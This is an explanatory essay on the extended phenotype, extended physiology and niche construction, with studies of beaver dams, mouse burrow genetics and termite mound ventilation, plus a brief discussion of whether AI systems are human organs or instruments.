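# Artifacts as extensions of the organism: extended phenotype, extended physiology, niche construction and AI

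## What does it mean to treat an artifact as part of its maker?

A beaver dam is a wall of branches and mud that beavers build across a stream. Biologists describe it in three ways. For Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist who published *The Extended Phenotype* in 1982, the dam is an effect of beaver genes, just as the beaver's teeth are. In the approach of J. Scott Turner, a physiologist who studies animal-built structures, the dam is part of the beaver's physiology, because beavers use it to manage the flow of water through their habitat much as a body manages the flows inside it. Researchers who study niche construction describe the dam as a change to the beaver's environment. In niche construction, organisms change their own or one another's environments, and so change the selection they face.

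The three descriptions agree on what the dam physically does but differ on which of its effects matter. In *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction*, Laland and Sterelny (2006) argue that standard evolutionary models include how dam building benefits the genes behind it but leave out how the lake changes selection on many other beaver traits. The lake does this by altering nutrient cycling, decomposition and the plants along the bank.

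None of this is enough to make the dam part of the beaver. Genes can affect things that no one would count as part of the animal, and an animal can change a river without making it part of itself. Of the three approaches, only Turner's treats an artifact as part of its maker, and it bases this on a claim about what physiology is.

### The basic terms

An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, as distinct from its genes. Natural selection makes heritable traits more common over generations when they help their bearers survive and reproduce. A gene that leads beavers to build better dams can spread because of the dams, just as a gene for harder teeth can spread because of the teeth. Dawkins's term "extended phenotype" covers effects like the dams, which lie outside the body that carries the gene and influence the gene's own spread. Many structures may not meet this last condition.

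Homeostasis is the persistence of function through work that offsets disturbance and decay. Turner, in an essay for *Inference* (2018), explains it with the potassium in a living cell. Potassium leaks out through the cell membrane, and membrane proteins pump it back in at the same rate, which keeps the concentration inside high. The pumping also takes potassium from the fluid outside, from which Turner infers that physiology cannot stop at the boundary across which it works. Extended physiology consists of regulated flows of matter and energy that an organism drives outside its skin, which is the same kind of process on a larger scale.

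The standard definition of an artifact, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is an object that someone makes intentionally for some purpose. Under that definition a dam counts only if beavers have intentions about dams, which would be difficult to establish. The encyclopedia's older entry, *Artifact* (2011), allows for "animal artifacts". Some wasps shape mud into round vessels and stock them with paralysed insects for their young, and according to the entry it is natural to call the vessel an artifact even if the behaviour is wholly innate. Any comparison of dams with computers needs this wider sense, so here an artifact is an object that an organism makes or alters for some use, whether the purpose comes from an intention or from natural selection. Waste does not qualify, because the encyclopedia distinguishes things made for a purpose from the residue of activity. A dam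 is therefore an artifact, but the wood chips around a felled tree are not. The definition does not specify who benefits from the use, because requiring a benefit to the maker would make one of the claims below true by definition.

The last term, function, means an effect that explains why a thing exists or persists. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. The sound is a by-product. Doctors find it useful, but it doesn't explain why people have hearts. A heart that moves no blood has failed even if it still thumps, and a silent one that moves blood properly is working. A function therefore sets a standard of success, and calling a function real means that this standard applies whatever an observer thinks.

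A part has an intrinsic function because of its role in a self-maintaining system. The heart, for example, supplies the body with blood, and the body feeds the heart. A thing has a derived function only because it serves another system that has needs or ends of its own. A kettle has no needs or ends, and its function is to heat water only because people want hot water.

### The view in five claims

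With these terms in place, the view can take the form of an argument.

1. Some structures that organisms build do work that keeps their makers alive.
2. Serving a living system is enough to give a thing a real function.
3. Artifacts serve the organisms that make them.
4. The functions of artifacts are therefore real, but they come from the maker.
5. AI systems are artifacts, so the same holds for them.

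This account combines ideas from several literatures and is not any one author's doctrine. Some researchers whose work supports one claim would probably reject another, and some claims are much better supported than others.

Claim 1 is the most secure. Laland and Sterelny count some 9,500 known species of ants and 2,000 of termites, almost all of which build nests of some kind, and more than 9,000 species of birds, most of which also build nests. Termites live in structures that even out temperature and humidity and keep out nearly every predator. Earthworms may be the more revealing case, because what they build hardly looks like a structure. *What's new about niche construction theory?*, a web page on the research programme, reports from Turner's work that earthworms have lived on land for millions of years and still have the physiology of freshwater worms. They survive on land because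 they change the soil so that they can draw water from it.

Claim 2 has to come from a theory of function. Biologists can establish what a nest does for a bird, but saying that the nest is for that is a further step. Philosophers who hold the organizational account take this step by defining a part's function as its contribution to maintaining a system that in turn maintains the part. Others define function by the history of selection, so for them present service to a living thing would not be enough.

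The closest source for claim 3 comes from the philosophy of technology, and it supports the claim only in part. *Varieties of Artifacts* (Heersmink, 2021) treats being "for something" as a distinctive feature of artifacts, and holds that an artifact's function usually lies in its effect on the world or on the user. A map's proper function, the one its designer intended, is to help people find their way. If someone uses it as a placemat, it has an improvised function as well. But Heersmink writes about users, and the person who uses a map is seldom the person who drew it, whereas the beavers that build a dam also live behind it. Human artifacts also serve aims other than survival. One of Heersmink's examples is the guitar, which is for making music and expressing feelings. Evidence about nests and burrows therefore can't be applied to human artifacts without first showing that "serving" means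 the same in both cases, or that the difference doesn't matter.

The idea behind claim 4, that purpose belongs to the living maker and the artifact's purpose derives from it, is close to a point the philosopher Adam Scarfe made in a letter to *Inference* (2018). Replying to Turner's essay, Scarfe observed that termites build and repair their mound purposively, but that the mound itself is not alive and has no purposiveness of its own. He did not offer a theory of derived function, but such a theory would build on this contrast between maker and artifact.

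Claim 5 says that AI systems are artifacts and that they have their functions in the way other artifacts do. The first part is easy to grant on Heersmink's definition, which counts any material product of human agency as an artifact and explicitly includes algorithms. The second part needs an argument. Rodrigues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI), Extended Phenotypes, and the Bio-Evolutionary Anthropocene Hypothesis*, describes AI systems as part of the extended human phenotype because people create them and keep them running. According to Rodrigues, AI depends entirely on humans, while humans can exist without AI. The paper is a preprint commentary and reports no data. Rodrigues also uses Dawkins's term without asking whether AI systems affect the spread of any human gene, as the term requires. The "maker" in this account is humanity as a whole, which is a different kind of maker from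 a family of beavers.

### Organisms beyond the skin

The idea that a living thing extends past its surface is older than genetics. Turner's essay traces it to the French physician Théophile de Bordeu, who observed at the end of the eighteenth century that a honeybee colony behaves in many ways like a single organism, with workers adjusting to one another as the organs of a body do. A century later, the idea also appealed to Claude Bernard, the physiologist whose work led to the idea of homeostasis.

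Silver Rattasepp's *The idea of extended organism in 20th century thought* traces a second line of thought, which began with ideas about the self. William James wrote in 1890 that it is hard to distinguish what a man calls "me" from what he calls "mine", and that the self in its widest sense includes a person's clothes, house and bank account. At about the same time, Ernst Mach held that the limits of the ego are indefinite and movable. Rattasepp concedes that musings about possessions prove little about organisms.

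In 1922 the biologist Francis Sumner set out a series of cases that bear on whether an artifact is part of its maker. Everyone places a bird's nest in the environment. A marine worm secretes its chalky tube from its own skin cells, but the tube has no living connection with the worm. A mollusc's shell does have such a connection, and pulling the animal out would seriously injure its tissues. Most people would count the shell as part of the mollusc, but the series offers no obvious place to draw the line between organism and environment.

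Later writers concluded that it was a mistake to look for a line between organism and environment. The psychologist Andras Angyal argued in 1941 that the two are "opposing directions" in one life process and cannot be separated in space. He distinguished what an organism governs for itself, such as the healing of a wound, from what reaches it from outside, such as the cut, and allowed that the self-governed part can grow outwards. Rattasepp illustrates the idea with a squirrel, whose fat under its skin and acorns in its den both serve as stores of food. John Dewey and Arthur Bentley wrote in 1949 that organisms live as much in processes across their skins as in processes within them. Dewey compared saying that an organism is in an environment to saying that a fire is in the wood, or in the oxygen. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers extended the point to thinking. They argued that something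 outside the head is part of a cognitive process if it plays a role that we would readily call cognitive were it inside.

Evolutionary biologists came to the subject separately and long paid it little attention. George Gaylord Simpson, a founder of the mid-century synthesis of genetics with Darwin's theory, wrote in 1949 that man was almost the only animal with any significant control over its environment. Laland and Sterelny call this the least tenable of the sceptical positions. Dawkins's *The Extended Phenotype* and the first of Richard Lewontin's essays on how organisms construct their environments both appeared in 1982. John Odling-Smee described ecological inheritance, the changed conditions that one generation leaves to later ones, in 1988, and Turner's *The Extended Organism* followed in 2000.

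These ideas are only loosely related. James wrote about what people feel to be theirs, Clark and Chalmers about where thinking happens, and Dawkins about which of a gene's effects natural selection can act on. Someone could accept any one of these views and reject the others, so the idea's long history supports it less than a list of names suggests.

### Organ or instrument

In *The Extended Organism* (quoted in Scarfe), Turner proposes that the structures animals build are organs, "in principle no different from" kidneys, hearts, lungs or livers. On this strong reading of what it means for an artifact to extend its maker, a beaver's dam is one of its organs. On the weak reading, the dam is an instrument, a separate thing that the beaver makes, uses and maintains.

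Steven Vogel (2000), who reviewed the book for *Nature*, opened with two cases that fit the two readings. A snail grows its shell, which is part of the snail, while a hermit crab has to find empty shells that fit, and its shell is "just clothing". A spider's web is harder to classify. People count hair as part of the body and a web as something the spider has built, yet a spider can eat its web and recycle the protein, which no one can do with hair. Vogel was sympathetic to Turner, but took the book's views as more a reminder than a radical revision.

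As the essay in *Inference* presents it, Turner's case for the strong reading rests on a series of boundaries at increasing scales. A cell works to keep conditions steady inside its membrane. Cells join into sheets that enclose spaces inside the body, the sheets form organs, and organs make up an organism with a skin. Organisms then modify their surroundings into further boundaries, so that the earthworm and the soil it has worked become one extended organism. The series shows the same kind of regulation at every scale, but it is less clear that everything a system regulates is part of that system. For example, a cell does not make the surrounding fluid part of itself by drawing potassium from it.

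Scarfe's objection is instead that a living thing produces its own components (autopoiesis) and a mound does not, and that termites are neither mere parts of a mound nor subordinate to any particular one. In his published reply, Turner acknowledges a large debt to the idea of autopoiesis and disputes whether it or homeostasis is more basic, but he does not return to the mound. He could have answered that a part need not be alive, since the shaft of a hair and the hard material of a snail's shell are dead, and both pass for parts of the animal. The strong reading therefore does not fail merely because mounds and dams are lifeless.

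The two readings have different consequences for claim 4. If the dam is an organ, it belongs to the self-maintaining system that it helps to sustain, and its function is intrinsic. Saying that the function comes from the maker would then add no more than saying that a heart's function comes from the body. If the dam is an instrument, its function is derived, and claim 4 is right as it stands. The numbered claims above therefore fit the weak reading, although Turner, who did the most to assemble the cases behind claim 1, had the strong one in mind. The readings also differ in which artifacts they cover. A structure that regulates an animal's water supply is at least a candidate for an organ, whereas a guitar is a poor candidate but easily counts as an instrument.

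The same choice between organ and instrument applies to AI. If AI systems were human organs, asking whether one had purposes apart from ours would make no more sense than asking it of a liver. If they are instruments, they are separate from us, and their functions come from people as long as the systems have no needs or ends of their own. Whether they have any is a question of fact. Rodrigues leans towards the first option with the phrase "AI is us". The argument from dependence does not show that AI systems are our organs, or that their functions come from us. Breeders made modern maize what it is, and it can hardly seed itself without farmers, but its roots still have the function of feeding the plant.

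## When does a built structure count as an extended phenotype?

Dawkins's argument starts from what geneticists already mean by a gene "for" something. In *Not Your Parents' Web of Life*, a review of *The Extended Phenotype*, Shalizi explains that this is a statistical claim about causes. A gene is for a trait if different versions of the gene (alleles) lead to differences in how the trait is distributed, given a particular background of other genes and surroundings. The evolutionary biologist Maynard Smith uses hair colour to show that the claim is only about differences in *Genes and Memes*, another review of the book. One can ask why one person's hair is dark and another's is blond, and they may differ because of genes or dye. But it makes no sense to ask whether hair colour itself is genetic, because hair of any colour takes both genes and an environment.

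### From tails to dams, and to other bodies

Genes encode proteins, and they affect traits such as the length of a beaver's tail only through a long chain of causes. Geneticists speak of genes for tail length without knowing most of that chain. For behaviour, the chain runs through the nervous system, and for a dam it runs one stage further, through wood and mud. Nothing in the definition of a phenotype restricts the chain to the inside of a body. If two versions of a gene lead beavers to build dams of different heights, the gene is for dam height in the same sense that another gene is for tail length. Rejecting this conclusion requires a reason to end the chain at the skin, and Shalizi sees no principled one.

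In a passage that Shalizi quotes, Dawkins argues that a dam can be an extended phenotype even though several beavers build it, which might seem to break the link between one animal's genes and the structure. He replies that the genes inside a body also produce their effects jointly. When two beavers with different gene variants work on the same dam, its height likewise reflects the interaction of their genes. The passage is a thought experiment about what a mutation for higher dams would do, not a report of an actual mutation.

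Dawkins (1982), in *The Extended Phenotype*, gives a chapter each to animal artifacts, parasites that alter their hosts, and action at a distance. Maynard Smith retells two of the parasite examples. Beetle larvae infected with the single-celled parasite *Nosema* grow to twice the normal size instead of turning into adults, apparently because the parasite makes the insect's own hormone. Freshwater shrimps usually keep to the bottom, but those carrying the young of a certain worm swim to the surface, where ducks eat them. The worm can develop further only inside a duck. If variation in the worm's genes affects where shrimps swim, then the swimming is a phenotype of those genes, even though the shrimp's muscles produce it.

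Genes can influence another organism without physical contact. The sight and sound of a young cuckoo influence the reed warbler that feeds it. Some orchids resemble female bees so closely that male bees try to mate with them and carry off their pollen.

Dawkins generalises from such cases to the thesis that an animal's behaviour tends to promote the survival of the genes for that behaviour, whichever body those genes are in. Shalizi reads the thesis as advice about where to look, since such genes may not exist in a given case. The advice is relevant to medicine because, before suppressing a symptom, a doctor would like to know whether it is the patient's defence or something the parasite causes to help itself spread. Maynard Smith mentions, as a speculation, the idea that cold viruses make people sneeze in order to reach new hosts.

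### The test

For a built structure to count as an extended phenotype, heritable variation in the structure must covary with variants of a gene and affect how far that gene spreads. A gene that changes the shape of a gull's foot, for example, also changes the gull's footprints. But unless the footprints affect how well gulls survive or breed, they are not an extended phenotype, because natural selection can't act on the gene through them.

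Suppose that 10 per cent of the beavers in a population carry a variant for higher dams, and that because of those dams they leave 1.05 offspring for every one that other beavers leave. To keep the sum simple, treat each beaver as carrying one copy of the gene and passing it on to all its young. If *p* is the variant's frequency and *w* its relative fitness, the frequency in the next generation is

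*p*′ = *pw* / (*pw* + 1 − *p*)

The carriers contribute 0.10 × 1.05 = 0.105 and the others 0.90, for a total of 1.005, so the variant's frequency rises from 0.10 to 0.105 / 1.005, or about 0.1045, in one generation. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 5 per cent every generation, so carriers make up half the population after about 45 generations. If higher dams did not affect breeding, *w* would be 1 and the frequency would stay at 0.10, however much the variant changed the dams.

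Because beavers share dams, non-carriers can benefit too. Suppose beavers behind high dams have 5 per cent more young, and that all carriers but only a fifth of non-carriers live behind one. Non-carriers average 1.01 times the baseline number of young, and the variant reaches only about 0.1036. If carriers and non-carriers were equally likely to live behind high dams, the variant would not spread at all. Dawkins's argument requires only that carriers be more likely, on average, to live behind high dams, which is a reasonable assumption because beavers live in families.

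### What the burrows of mice show

Some of the most detailed evidence on the genetics of an animal-built structure comes from two closely related species of North American mice. Oldfield mice dig a long entrance tunnel to a nest chamber and a second tunnel from the nest to just below the surface, which lets them escape if a snake comes in through the entrance. Deer mice dig a short tunnel with no escape route. *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice* (Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra, 2013) reports measurements of 30 oldfield burrows at eight wild sites. The burrows were shallower in silty soil, but their length did not differ significantly between sites.

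This uniformity makes the test harder to apply, because there is no difference to trace when every animal has the same variant. Weber and colleagues solved this problem by crossing the two species. They put each mouse in an enclosure with 700 kg of packed sand for two nights, then made a polyurethane cast of its burrow. The mice came from cages and had never dug before, but each species still dug its usual kind of burrow.

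All 13 hybrids from the cross dug escape tunnels, and their entrance tunnels were about as long as those of the oldfield parent, so a single copy of the oldfield variants seems to be enough for both traits. The researchers then mated the hybrids with deer mice and tested 272 of the young. Each of these mice had an even chance of inheriting any given oldfield variant. About one in eight dug an entrance tunnel of oldfield length, roughly the proportion expected if that length requires three independent variants (½ × ½ × ½). Escape tunnels appeared in 46 per cent of cases, close to the half expected if one variant is responsible.

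Genetic markers gave a similar result. Three regions, each on a different chromosome, affected the length of the entrance tunnel, and the oldfield version of each added about 3 cm. Mice with the oldfield version of a region on a fourth chromosome were 30 per cent more likely to dig an escape tunnel. The three length regions together accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in entrance length, and the fourth region for about 6 per cent of the variation in escape tunnels. Much of the remainder is probably not genetic, since Weber and colleagues attributed only about 24 per cent of the variation in burrow length to genetics.

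In a later preprint, *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*, Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023) bred one region of oldfield mouse chromosome 4, less than half a per cent of the genome, into deer mice. Mice without the region dug burrows averaging 11.0 cm, while siblings with one copy averaged 13.6 cm. The researchers also filmed the mice digging in a transparent tube. Carriers spent no more time digging than their siblings, but a larger share of their digging movements were kicks that throw loose sand backwards with both hind legs (7.6 per cent against 4.2 per cent). The region's estimated effect shrank as the experiments isolated it more closely, from 4.4 cm in the original backcross mice to 3.6 cm after further crosses and 2.6 cm in the isolated line, so the early figures were probably somewhat too high.

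The preprint doesn't identify the gene or nerve cells responsible, but it suggests looking at the spinal cord circuits that coordinate the limbs. Hu, York and colleagues (2022), in *cis-Regulatory changes in locomotor genes are associated with the evolution of burrowing*, had already searched for candidate genes in the brains of hybrids. A hybrid's cells contain both species' versions of a gene, so if one version is more active than the other, the cause must lie in the DNA at or near the gene. The balance between the two versions changed in 177 genes when the mice burrowed. Thirty-one of these genes affect the coordination of movement, and in 26 of those 31, burrowing raised the activity of the oldfield version more than that of the other version. The movement genes also tend to lie near stretches of the genome associated with burrow length. But the comparison used three hybrids in each condition,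 and nobody altered a gene to see whether the digging changed.

Hoekstra and Robinson (2022), in *Behavioral genetics and genomics*, think it unlikely that there are genes "for burrowing" and want scientists to drop the phrase, because most genes affect many traits and none specifies a behaviour. This is a fair warning about how people hear the phrase, but it doesn't conflict with Dawkins's definition. Under that definition, a stretch of DNA that changes how a mouse kicks, and thereby how long its burrow is, counts as being "for" both the kicking and the burrow length.

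The mice clearly pass the first half of the test, but the evidence for the second half is indirect. In all four regions that Weber and colleagues mapped, the oldfield variant lengthened the entrance tunnel or made an escape tunnel more likely, and they consider this consistent with natural selection. The support is weak, because four regions would all agree by chance one time in eight, and because the researchers chose these species for how much their burrows differ. The pattern that Hu and colleagues found in 26 of 31 genes is harder to attribute to chance, but it concerns gene activity, not the survival of mice. Hoekstra and Robinson still describe it as a hypothesis that the burrow keeps oldfield mice alive in open country with little cover. None of these studies compared the number of offspring produced by wild mice with longer and shorter burrows.

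In the shrimp example, by contrast, the missing evidence is genetic. According to Maynard Smith, mallards are more likely to swallow infected shrimps than healthy ones, which clearly benefits the worm. But he describes no genetic differences between worms in how strongly they affect their hosts.

### Why a building is not its architect's extended phenotype

People often asked Dawkins whether a building is part of its architect's extended phenotype. He said no in *Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended*, his 2004 reply to several critics. On his account, something is an extended phenotype only if it could be an adaptation that benefits the alleles responsible for variation in it. A building does not qualify because how it turns out does not make its architect's alleles more or less common. This reasoning does not depend on humans being special or on architects planning what they do.

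Genes may well have some influence on how people design buildings, for example by affecting how well they think about space. That would satisfy the first half of the test. But a sound roof mostly benefits clients and tenants, who are no more likely than anyone else to carry the architect's genetic variants. In terms of the beaver example, carriers and non-carriers live behind the same dams, so the variant's frequency stays at 0.10.

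The exclusion therefore depends on who builds and who benefits. If people built their own shelters, and heritable differences in how they built affected how many of their children survived, the shelters would count as extended phenotypes. A celebrated architect might have more children because of her buildings, but the buildings would count only if some allele regularly led to such buildings and spread as a result. The same condition applies to proposals to count human culture in general as an extended phenotype.

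In his 2004 reply, Dawkins also excludes changes that organisms make to their surroundings merely as a by-product of living there. A beaver's lake counts to the extent that it affects the spread of the genes behind the dam, but its effects on the insects that breed in it don't count unless they feed back on those genes. Laland (2004), in *Extending the Extended Phenotype*, one of the articles Dawkins was answering, objects that such an account leaves out many of the ways built structures affect evolution.

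### Are genes the only things that count?

Dawkins states the test in terms of genes because he takes genes to be replicators, things whose structure is copied accurately enough for selection to accumulate changes. The ethologist Patrick Bateson had asked why, if a bird is a gene's way of making another gene, it isn't equally a nest's way of making another nest. Dawkins answered in 1982 that nests, unlike genes, do not pass on their variations. If a bird happens to weave a pine needle into a grass nest, its descendants will not build nests with pine needles as a result.

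Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison, in *The Extended Replicator* (1996), keep the idea of a replicator but deny that genes are the only ones. They argue that no simple causal criterion separates the role of genes in development from that of other factors. They think genes differ from most of those factors by representing features of the organism that develops, but that some other things also represent such features and are replicators too.

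Jablonka (2004), in *From replicators to heritably varying phenotypic traits*, makes the more radical proposal of starting from traits that vary and recur over the generations, whatever makes them recur. She argues that this fits better with what biologists know about genes and traits and gives the organism a more active role in evolution. She cites research on a form of toadflax with unusually symmetrical flowers. One gene in these plants has the same DNA sequence as in ordinary toadflax but carries different chemical marks, which the plants can pass on to their offspring. A style of nest or other structure could also run in families without any genetic difference behind it, for example if young birds learned the style from their parents.

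Dawkins answers that replicators don't have to consist of DNA. He had proposed the meme, a unit of culture that spreads from brain to brain, and in 2004 he allowed that his "no" about buildings might soften if one admitted memes or some epigenetic replicator. Any candidate would still have to copy its own variations, and its spread would have to depend on their effects. The copying needn't always be equally accurate. Shalizi points out, in discussing groups and species, that it can be sloppier when selection is stronger. Maynard Smith mentions a further difficulty with memes. A limerick gets from one brain to another only when someone recites it, whereas cells copy a gene without going through its effects.

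Experiments have largely settled the matter for the burrows. In *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017) found that pups raised by foster parents of the other species still dug the burrows of their own species. The hybrids in the 2013 study had deer mouse mothers and oldfield mouse fathers, and they dug like their fathers. The difference is therefore unlikely to come from anything a mother does before or after birth. But these results cover only two species of mice, and the critics' point has more force for animals that learn from one another.

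### Why a structure exists, and what it belongs to

If a structure passes the test, we can explain why it exists. Earlier variants that led animals to build it spread because of what it did. This explanation is useful to anyone who defines function by the history of selection, as the selected-effect account does. It is less useful for the claim that an artifact's function comes from its living maker. In Maynard Smith's summary, Dawkins thinks that the eye evolved for the benefit of the replicators responsible for it. By the same reasoning, the ultimate beneficiary of the dam would be the genes, not the beaver.

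The explanation also doesn't make the dam part of the beaver. A reed warbler's feeding of a young cuckoo may be a phenotype of cuckoo genes, but nobody concludes that the warbler is part of the cuckoo. When Dawkins discusses what an organism is, in the last chapter of the book, he relies on a different idea. According to Maynard Smith, the crucial question for him is whether a new individual grows from a single cell. A dandelion seedling does, but a nettle that comes up from the underground roots of another nettle does not. A beaver's teeth and tail develop from the same cell as the rest of its body and the dam does not, so by this criterion the dam is not part of the beaver, however much beaver genes affect the dam's height. Turner bases his case for including the dam on physiology.

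## Is a termite mound an organ of the colony?

When a living cell pumps potassium in, it also removes potassium from the fluid outside. Turner uses this example to show that any work an organism does across a boundary also changes the environment on the other side, which he holds must be so because matter and energy are conserved. An animal that breathes out carbon dioxide adds it to the surrounding air. Outdoors nobody would notice, because the wind carries the gas away.

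In an enclosed space the same breathing matters much more, as a simple balance shows. Suppose that the occupants of a nest give off carbon dioxide at a rate *M*, and that *G* measures how easily gas escapes. Gas escapes faster the more its concentration in the nest (*C*) exceeds the concentration outside (*C*₀), so the level settles when

*M* = *G*(*C* − *C*₀), or *C* − *C*₀ = *M*/*G*

On open ground, *G* is so large that the difference stays close to zero whatever the animals do. Walls make *G* small, so the occupants' breathing largely determines the composition of the air inside. If the occupants can also change *G*, for example by building, they can hold the difference steady as *M* rises, regulating the air outside their bodies much as a body regulates its blood.

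Turner concludes that the line between an organism and its inanimate surroundings is one of degree, and depends on whether the organism's own flows of matter and energy dominate the physical ones. One objection is that most environments are far too large for an organism to affect, as the sea is for a fish. Turner answers that organisms create new environments on which they can impose homeostasis. Termites can change the air in a nest, for example, even though they can't change the air of the savanna. This answer works for organisms that build, but it also limits the conclusion, because whatever an organism has not brought under control remains outside the organism.

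Steady conditions alone do not show that anything is regulating them. Turner compares a large elephant with a large rock. Both stay at a steady temperature inside, but the rock does so only because heat enters and leaves it slowly, whereas the elephant produces heat at the rate it loses it. He holds that, by this standard, termites do not regulate the temperature of their nests, although termite mounds became famous for its steadiness. *Termite mound architecture and climate control* (Karibi-Botoye, Theraulaz and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that nest temperatures vary by 0 to 4°C over a day while the air outside varies by up to 20°C. Much of that steadiness could be due to slow heat transfer, as in the rock. Turner bases his case mainly on the gases in the nest.

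### Inside the mound

His main example is *Macrotermes michaelseni*, a termite of the African savanna. The colony lives in an underground nest below the mound, where it grows a fungus called *Termitomyces*. *The Longevity of Colonies of Fungus-Growing Termites* (Wisselink, Aanen and van 't Padje, 2020) describes how the termites farm it. Older workers bring in dead plant material. Younger ones mix it with fungal spores in their guts and deposit the mixture as a comb. The fungus digests the plant matter, and the termites eat the fungus's spore-bearing growths first and the old comb later.

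Few termites enter the mound above the nest, except to patrol, build or repair it. According to *How the thermal environment shapes the structure of termite mounds*, a typical mound in Turner's survey of 303 in northern Namibia was about 2.1 m high and 2.4 m across the base, with tunnels taking up 18 per cent of its volume. The tunnels meet in a wide vertical passage at the centre and branch towards the surface, where they end in small channels through which workers carry out soil. The walls are porous too. In *The architectural design of smart ventilation and drainage systems in termite nests*, Singh, Muljadi and colleagues (2019) combined X-ray images with simulated flows and found that a network of larger microscopic pores makes nest walls ten to a hundred times more permeable.

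In 2004 Turner put the heat output of a *Macrotermes* colony at 50 to 250 watts. He reported that about 95 per cent of the air in the nest is exchanged every 20 minutes or so, and that the partial pressure of oxygen stays 1 to 2 kilopascals below the atmospheric level, which is about 21 kilopascals at sea level.

Other measurements support the figure for heat. Karibi-Botoye and colleagues cite an estimate that a colony of two million termites needs 240 litres of oxygen a day. Respiration releases roughly 21 kilojoules per litre of oxygen, so the colony would produce about 58 watts. In *Production of metabolic gases by nests of the termite Macrotermes jeanneli*, Darlington, Zimmerman and colleagues (1997) studied a Kenyan species whose nests release all their gas through a single outlet. Large nests gave off 800 to 1,500 litres of carbon dioxide a day, or about 195 to 365 watts of heat if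 they used a litre of oxygen for each litre of carbon dioxide. Some of the gas probably came from tree roots and other soil organisms, so the upper figure may be too high. Turner drew on this study for his numbers on a different species, which makes them somewhat less certain.

The mound also needs constant upkeep. Turner (2004), in *Extended physiology of an insect-built structure*, estimates that roughly a cubic metre of soil erodes from it each year, and that workers replace the loss with soil from deep underground. A typical mound has a volume of only two or three cubic metres, so at that rate the termites would renew most of it within about three years. The estimate is rough, since Turner elsewhere gives a figure of several hundred kilograms a year, and a cubic metre of soil weighs more than a tonne. Even at the lower rate, the mound keeps its shape only because termites keep rebuilding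 it. It therefore meets the definition of homeostasis, apart from anything it does for the air.

### How poor ventilation could lead to rebuilding

A lung adjusts to the body's needs. For the mound to do the same, the state of the air in the nest has to affect what the termites build. Turner proposes that it does so through a feedback loop. When ventilation falls short, carbon dioxide builds up and oxygen falls. The distribution of these gases through the tunnels guides workers as they carry soil, and they extend the mound upwards, where the wind is stronger. The taller mound catches more wind, the air freshens and building slows.

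The best-documented part of the loop is the repair of damage. When an animal or erosion breaks through the wall, gusts from outside disturb the air in the nest, and within minutes workers begin to climb into the mound. They lay down grains of soil stuck together with a scented saliva. The scent attracts other workers, who add more grains, so building speeds up without any termite directing it, a process biologists call stigmergy. When the scent fades, the workers spend several weeks dismantling rough edges and moving the soil outwards to the surface. In one experiment, researchers scraped away an entire mound but left the nest intact. Within 90 days the termites had rebuilt the mound in its former shape, including the tilt of its spire.

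A breach lets in too much moving air, but Turner's loop also has to work when there is too little. His evidence for this is a comparison between colonies. Larger colonies use more oxygen and tend to build larger mounds, yet he found no difference in nest oxygen across three size classes of mound. In terms of the balance above, *G* seems to rise with *M*. Regulation would produce this pattern, but the comparison did not test whether a mound responds when its colony's demand for oxygen changes. Turner wrote only that the regulation "probably" arises through the distribution of gases.

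### What moves the air?

The loop also depends on wind to ventilate the nest, and researchers have disputed for decades whether it does. The entomologist Martin Lüscher proposed that the colony's own heat circulates the air. According to Natural History (2002), he thought warm air rises from the nest through the mound, cools, and sinks through passages near the surface, where fresh air diffuses in through the walls. Harvard Magazine recounts that the designers of the Eastgate Centre, an office building in Harare that opened in 1996, modeled it on this mechanism.

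Turner pumped a tracer gas into mounds and timed how quickly it cleared. The gas seemed to clear faster when it was windy, so he suggested that gusts slosh air back and forth through the tunnels. But the tracer could not show what moved the air, and nobody had reliably measured the slow currents in a living mound, where termites attack any instrument within minutes and plaster it with mud. Harvard SEAS's *How termites ventilate* reports that Turner helped the Harvard physicist L. Mahadevan and his colleagues plan a direct test.

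King, Ocko and Mahadevan (2015), in *Termite mounds harness diurnal temperature oscillations for ventilation*, studied 25 mounds of the Asian species *Odontotermes obesus* near Bangalore. Their sensor had three glass beads, each 0.3 mm across, in a vertical line. A short pulse of current warmed the middle bead, and the air carried more of the heat to the bead above if it was rising, or to the bead below if it was sinking. To avoid attacks, the researchers left the sensor in a mound for no more than about five minutes at a time. They also took a second reading with the sensor upside down, so that they would not mistake a fault in the device for an air current.

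In 78 of the flutes, the hollow ridges down the outside of these mounds, air generally moved gently upwards by day and faster downwards at night. King and colleagues attribute this to the thin flutes warming and cooling faster than the massive central chimney. In the morning the flutes heat up first, so air rises in them and sinks through the chimney. After dark they cool first, and the circulation reverses. In the one mound where the team tracked carbon dioxide, it reached nearly 6 per cent in the nest during the day, when the air moved slowly, and fell once the stronger night-time circulation began.

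Several checks counted against the other explanations. An abandoned mound with no termites to heat it showed the same daily reversal, although its night-time currents were weaker than in live mounds. The cycle therefore doesn't depend on the colony's heat, though one abandoned mound can't rule out that the heat contributes. A powerful fan just outside a live mound produced no gusts inside. From tests on a piece of wall, King and colleagues calculated that the strongest local winds, about 5 metres per second, would push air through the wall at no more than 0.01 mm per second, about a thousandth of the speed of the air in the tunnels. Gas still escapes by diffusing through the wall's pores.

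These mounds were sheltered and built by a different species from the one Turner had studied in open country. The Harvard group therefore repeated the test on *M. michaelseni* in Namibia, with Turner as a co-author. *Solar powered ventilation of African termite*, published in 2017, reports 121 measurements from about 30 mounds. The speed and direction of the air again followed the temperature difference between the edge and the centre of the mound, with a correlation of 0.76. Wind played a smaller part. Small, rapid fluctuations in the air inside rose with wind speed only above about 3 metres per second, and they were smaller than the steady current 90 per cent of the time.

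Wind may matter more at other times of the year. The researchers worked in the dry season (April and May of 2014 and 2015), when termites build less and the walls let less air through. In the wet season workers may open more channels to the surface, which could account for Turner's earlier results. Karibi-Botoye and colleagues describe solar heating as the most widely accepted explanation, but add that in some other mounds, such as those of *Cubitermes*, gas moves mainly by diffusion.

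### How much regulation is left?

Turner and his Harvard colleagues disagreed about what pushes the air, but in both explanations the mound does respiratory work by turning energy from outside the colony into useful circulation. King and colleagues compare the mound to an external lung. They calculate that gas would need about four days to diffuse two metres through still air, so an underground colony would struggle without some such circulation.

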